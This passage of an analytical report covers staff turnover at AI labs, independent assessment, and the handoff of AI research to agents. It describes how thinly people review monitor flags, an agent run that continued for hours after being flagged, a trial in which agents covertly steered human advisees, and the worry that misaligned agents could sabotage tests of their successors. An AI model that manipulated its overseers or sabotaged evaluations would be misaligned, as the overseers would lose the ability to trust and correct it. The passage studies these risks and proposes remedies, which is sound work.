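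METR's first major assessment under the new access partly answers this criticism. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, probably with the help of its own AI systems, and the finding prompted calls for regulation. An assessor beholden to Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped midway through the assessment. That figure would have shown whether a lab was cutting its safety work before its researchers started to leave.

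Assessors can resign too, and they come from the same small pool as lab staff. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR, and Mikita Balesni co-wrote several of Apollo's papers before working at OpenAI. Moving experienced researchers from a lab's safety team to the organization that assesses the lab could improve the assessments but weaken the lab's safety work.

### Handing the work to AI agents

Labs have also found that they can depend less on their staff by giving the work to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues of Apollo Research, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to these agents, including doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, until no human is left in the process.

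Having AI do the work is the most advanced of these measures. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase. Between February and August 2026, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. In this work, agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic statement that, in one recent project, agents designed every experiment and "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played".

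A safety team that keeps losing people can use an AI agent to rerun a departed colleague's experiments overnight, and the instructions the agent worked from remain on file. Agents also work much faster than the people around them. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human, so the same work would take a fifth of the time if the people could be removed without any loss of quality. That would help a team with ten days to test a model, but it also gives a lab racing its competitors a strong reason to remove the people.

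Human review is already limited. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. In one incident OpenAI described, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. People still make the final decisions on training and release, though some of these decisions may become formalities. In one trial, researchers secretly told AI agents which option to favor, and the people the agents advised chose that option 86% of the time.

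Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry that a lab will unknowingly hand control to agents that don't share its aims, and that those agents will sabotage tests of their successors. Delegating work to agents also affects dissent, which their report doesn't discuss. An employee who thinks a test is inadequate can refuse to sign the result, report it to the state or resign in public. A company can train an agent to raise concerns, and a well-made one might do so more reliably than a tired or frightened employee. But the company can also retrain or replace an agent whose objections are inconvenient, and an agent can't report to a regulator unless somebody lets it.

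The remedies that Pistillo and colleagues propose would help here as well. They want labs to list the decisions that only humans may make. They also want labs to plant flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval, to see how many the staff reject. A low rejection rate would show that staff were approving whatever the agents submitted. American airport security uses a similar method, projecting fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

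Delegating work to agents may also make a lab more dependent on its remaining experts. If only five people can still tell when an agent's safety analysis is wrong, losing one of them matters more than losing one of 50 who ran the experiments by hand. Replacing that person could also take longer, because junior researchers used to acquire this judgment by doing the work that agents now do. When David Robinson left OpenAI, his colleagues kept the published account of how the company monitors its internal agents, which he wrote with five others, but they could no longer consult him.
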